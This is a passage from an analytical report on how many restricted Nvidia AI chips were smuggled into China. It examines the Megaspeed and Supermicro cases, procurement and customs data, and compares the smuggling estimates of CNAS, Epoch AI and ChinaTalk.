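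But the gap between the two counts does not measure how many chips were smuggled, and part of it may exist because the counts cover different periods. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer model than the B200, that November. If Nvidia's count stopped in June, this batch alone explains about a third of the difference. Megaspeed may also have bought from resellers whose sales Nvidia did not record. And a server that went to Malaysia and then to Indonesia could appear as an import in both countries, unless whoever compiled the data removed duplicates.

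A second gap is between what Megaspeed imported and what anyone has seen. More than half of the 136,000 GPUs belonged to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of these when they visited the data centres, so some 60,000 or more must have been somewhere else.

Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. The explanation is plausible, because a company that rushed to buy before a May deadline could easily have ended up with more servers than it had room to run. Still, most of the Blackwell chips had arrived over six months earlier, and leaving well over a billion dollars' worth of fast-ageing hardware in storage for that long would be expensive for a rental business. Storage also does not explain why Nvidia's record of sales was too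 low.

Bloomberg's November 2026 article made the inspections look weaker. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

Other evidence suggests a link to China but doesn't prove it. In 2024 Megaspeed circulated a presentation in Mandarin that described a large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company using the same branding had advertised for people to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a site in Shanghai. But Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export rules.

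The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed in a joint statement on November 16, 2026 that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation. Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead after federal agents visited its Singapore office in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The New York Times reported that the Commerce inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026), while EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the prosecutors. Both accounts could be true. As of November 11, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed.

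Investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed is really a Chinese company with a Singapore address. If it is, it could have broken US rules by acquiring the chips, even if they are all still in Malaysia. A conviction on that ground would not show that anyone had smuggled chips into China.

On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported a still larger total of $13.3 billion, based on 110 internal contract approvals it had seen from 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The documents "do not show hardware reaching China". The total includes deposits and loans as well as contracts, so it is not a sum of purchases, and about $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing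 deals* (2026).

The largest entries concern an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, Apex Enterprise Solutions. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad, so on paper Apex was renting. The US government put Apex and Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on November 23 over possible diversion. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

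### Why the public records show so few chips

The newest figure from Chinese procurement records is tiny compared with these billions. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, enough to fill seven servers, for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

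The count is a minimum. It covers about six months of government records and, like the 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that C4ADS found in trade data, includes only chips that a document named. A university that ordered "a computing server" would not have shown up, nor would private companies, which probably buy most of the smuggled chips. The 56 chips that did show up were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, supplied through companies without the usual credentials.

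A count of 56 chips can't be scaled up to a reliable total, because nobody knows what share of purchases names the chip. The institutions bought 560 chips if the share is one in ten, but 56,000 if it is one in a thousand. C4ADS's work is more useful for showing who buys the chips and by what routes than for estimating how many there are.

### Nvidia's "no evidence"

In July 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Hsu's guilty plea that October established that diversion had gone on for months before that statement. Nvidia may not have known about Hsu, and it claimed only that it had no evidence. But the Commerce Department had asked it in May for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia had put the company on a "no sell" list. A supplier can cut off a customer on suspicion alone, so the July statement may still have been true,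 but Nvidia had more cause for concern than a reader of it would have guessed.

Nvidia's account of Megaspeed then changed. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and planned to visit again. It also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, whereas C4ADS thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

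These assurances depended on inspections, which can easily fail if an inspector only counts boxes and reads labels. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, cameras filmed Sun and others in December 2025 using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before a Commerce Department visit.

In the same month, The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Its anonymous sources said that companies set up servers in Southeast Asian data centres to pass inspection, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* calls these "ghost" data centres. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of this and called such smuggling "farfetched", but said it follows up every tip. The dummy servers make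 it hard to defend calling the method "farfetched", but the Supermicro case does not confirm that DeepSeek was involved, and the story still rests on sources whom readers cannot assess.

American officials have also contradicted the company's general picture, sometimes without referring to it. Jay Clayton, the US attorney whose office is prosecuting the Supermicro case, said that schemes of this kind "generate billions of dollars in ill-gotten gains". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. He was criticizing another department during a political row, so his accusation adds little to the evidence on Megaspeed itself.

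Nvidia profits when its chips are sold to Megaspeed, which is a reason to have someone other than Nvidia count the chips Megaspeed holds.

Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia in the Supermicro and Megaspeed investigations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. When Reuters asked about the $13.3 billion in contracts, Nvidia said it was cooperating with congressional investigations and that its policy was to comply with export controls. It also said it did not plan to sell to Aivres, a Californian server maker that had supplied Megaspeed and has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US blacklist.

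## Estimating the total from partial evidence

Contracts, indictments and customs forms each cover part of the trade, and nobody has counted all of it. Published estimates of the national total come from models, mainly those of CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Their analysts start from newspaper investigations and criminal cases, then use judgement to fill in what reporters and prosecutors missed. They can base an estimate on the dealers who sell chips inside China or on the known cases of diversion abroad.

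### Counting dealers

CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024 mainly by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It started from the Wall Street Journal's figure of 70 dealers, assumed the true number could be half or double that, and settled on a range of 38 to 150. For each dealer's sales, it used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges for dealers and chips per dealer gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, which suit ranges this lopsided, are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips each, for a total of about 118,000.

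Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about sales per dealer. If every dealer sold exactly 1,565 chips, the total would lie between 59,000 and 235,000. If there were exactly 75 dealers but their sales were still uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 15,000 to 900,000. A better count of dealers, the thing journalists are best placed to provide, would therefore not narrow the range much.

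The evidence on sales is thin. CNAS derived an average of about 200 chips a year per dealer from news reports and used it as the bottom of its range. The rest of the range is higher because reporters had heard of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and may have missed the most professional smugglers. That is reasonable, since a few big dealers can outsell all the others together, but CNAS relied on judgement to set a midpoint nearly eight times the average in the reports.

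CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input and calculates the total. The median was about 140,000 chips. This is higher than 118,000 probably because CNAS also included a second route, in which real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips and send some of them on to China. CNAS assumed that one to ten such companies each ordered 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 percent of them. The midpoints give roughly 63,000 chips, but CNAS saw only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale. The allegations about Supermicro's servers and Megaspeed both resemble this route, so 20 percent now looks too low, at least for 2025.

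None of this independently confirms the newspaper investigations, because both the dealer count and the sales figures come largely from them. CNAS's own search of online marketplaces found a similar number of vendors, which partly supports the count but not the sales figures.

Sales between dealers could inflate both this total and the Financial Times's. If the average chip passes through two dealers before it reaches a user, 118,000 sales amount to only 59,000 chips. CNAS allowed for one business running several online shops, but neither it nor Epoch AI, which built its own version of the dealer model, describes lowering its estimate to account for trade between dealers. Epoch AI does scale its result up, because it assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers and wants to include the rest. The same adjustment would turn 118,000 into 144,000.

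For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate to 20 to 200 dealers because fewer reporters had counted them. For the months of the H20 ban, it also raised the upper limit on each dealer's sales to an annual rate of 40,000 chips, to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era. The Financial Times's estimate of $400 million in sales for that company comes to about 9,500 chips in a quarter at $42,000 each, or 38,000 a year. Epoch AI's upper limit therefore depends on the newspaper's estimate for a single dealer.

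### Adding up known cases

Epoch AI's other model starts from a list of 12 alleged or admitted cases, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so these two make up almost 90 percent of the total. The next largest is Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, at around 10,000. Its chief executive stands accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald is one of the two analysts behind the CNAS estimate.)

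The list includes all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, although prosecutors specified only $510 million worth as having reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its simulation that between half and all of the servers reached China. The lower limit is defensible because the indictment alleges that "most of the servers" the pass-through company ordered went there. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is much weaker, Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China.

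It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations, with a median accuracy of 80 percent. Finally it allows for smuggling that nobody has detected. The midpoints show roughly how this works:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All known cases | 282,000 |
| Count three-quarters of Supermicro and half of Megaspeed | 191,000 |
| Assume the allegations are 80% accurate | 153,000 |
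| Divide by a detection rate of 25% | 612,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI drew on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for the rate, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The median is about the same in both, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimated total. In the simplified calculation above, a rate of 80 percent gives 191,000 H100-equivalents, 60 percent gives 255,000, and 10 percent gives 1.5 million.

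Applying one detection rate to every case is also questionable, because a $2.5 billion scheme is harder to hide than a suitcase of chips. Dividing the known total by 25 percent implies that undetected smuggling is three times as large as all the known cases, including Supermicro. If investigators had already found every giant scheme and the 25 percent applied only to smaller ones, the total would drop to about 225,000. They probably haven't found them all, since the EarthMade case became public about five months after Epoch AI published its list.

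### Why the models agree

Epoch AI's dealer model gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, not far from its case model's 530,000. Epoch AI combines the two by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the case model, and gets a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval's lower bound is higher than in either model alone, because an average is very low only when both draws are low.

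That extra precision is justified only if the two models have unrelated errors. But five of the 12 cases, including William's, are also part of the dealer evidence, and some of the servers in the Financial Times's report may have come from the Supermicro scheme. A more cautious reader could use the full range of both models, 180,000 to 2.3 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 452,000. Epoch AI dates that estimate to April 2025, but it takes in the Supermicro charges of March 2026, so it must be about a year younger. In H100-equivalents, the three compare as follows:

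| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – | 13,000 to 599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100. CNAS had assumed that about a third were weaker A100s, so this adds roughly 37,000 to the total. ChinaTalk also seems to have made its interval by adding CNAS's low end for 2024 to its own low end for 2025, and likewise for the high ends, since the sums match exactly. An interval made this way is too wide unless both years are sure to be wrong in the same direction.

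The estimates overlap comfortably, but they share so many inputs that their agreement is weak evidence for any of them. Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's and used the same ranges for 2024. For 2025, both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk drew on the Financial Times's report and the Supermicro indictment. Analysts from CNAS and ChinaTalk also commented on Epoch AI's work before publication. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the B200's generation.

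A single news story can change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 before the Supermicro charges to 312,000 after them. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. It gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024, but its later median for that year was 11 times as high. CNAS also concedes that it probably underestimated the difficulties, because it focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail.

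### Two checks on Epoch AI's total

The Financial Times reported $1 billion of chips over three months, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is 9 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025, which averages 120,000 per quarter. If the median is right and those three months were ordinary, the newspaper missed nearly two-thirds of the trade in that period. It missed more if the H20 ban made those months unusually busy. It may well have missed that much, since its figure was a minimum based on the contracts it had obtained.

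At $42,000 each, the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would have cost buyers nearly $12 billion. That is a lot for an underground market, but Chinese buyers had spent even more on H20s before the ban, so the demand existed.

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on accounts from dealers or prosecutors. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would be expected to produce such a gap, because smugglers have good reason to hide the servers' destination when they leave Malaysia but much less reason to hide their origin when they reach China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips at about $34,000 each, the average for Megaspeed's imports.

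That would be about a fifth of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years, all passing through one country. It does not show whether the other four-fifths exist. The $3.2 billion may not all be contraband, because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons and many servers contain no banned chips.

### The officials who said 25,000

Some estimates are much lower. Two senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg that the number of banned chips in China was closer to 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Bloomberg's July 2025 report covered plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. It found no proof that China had the chips for these projects, so the plans are not evidence of a larger stock. People familiar with the US investigations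 also doubted that any smuggling network could supply 100,000 chips to a single region.

Invezz (2025) attributed the 25,000 figure simply to "US officials" and presented it as current. But the Biden administration had left office in January, before dealers in China began selling B200s, and its officials may have been describing an earlier market. Neither account explains how the officials got the number. The ten smaller cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 29,000 chips, so the officials may have counted only the smuggling they knew about.

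The figure of 25,000 chips is low but possible for the end of 2024, and it lies inside CNAS's 90% interval of about 17,000 to 780,000. It is almost certainly too low for the summer of 2025, because the contracts reported by the Financial Times alone imply that about as many chips arrived in three months. According to CNAS, a Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country, but this was also a guess.

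### What the Megaspeed disclosures change

Epoch AI published its estimate on April 29, 2026, and the next day added it to its public data on who owns the world's AI chips. The estimate predates the November 2026 disclosures about Megaspeed. These matter a great deal to this kind of model because each chip in a known case adds about three chips to the national total, after the model discounts for accuracy and divides by the detection rate.

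The simplified calculation's total of 612,000 H100-equivalents falls to about 435,000 if Megaspeed smuggled nothing and rises to 790,000 if it smuggled all 50,000 missing chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said the company "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. That would support the lower figure, but Nvidia has not published the count.

Two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list and about half its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The implied price of roughly $31,000 a chip is believable, but both sources are anonymous, and Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of these chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. The models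 behind the existing estimates also already allow for undiscovered smuggling, so adding all 240,000 chips to those estimates would be a mistake.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its interval would make them the majority. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is only 16 percent of its total of 2.8 million. Much of the difference arises because ChinaTalk also counts about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. Without those, its smuggled share rises to 25 percent.

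ChinaTalk published a separate estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models need, that also came to about 2.8 million. This supports the overall total but not the smuggled part, since Chinese companies can meet the same need with rented or domestic chips.

The smuggled share also depends on whether the chips are used to train models or to run them. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally count as only 224,000 H100s. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. CNAS estimated the smuggled share of the computing power China acquired in 2024 at 1 to 40 percent for training, with a median of 10 percent, and 1 to 30 percent for running models, with a median of 6 percent.

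Legal sales of stronger chips have so far been small compared with smuggling. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump agreed to allow them in December 2025. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these imports equal less than a tenth of even ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips.
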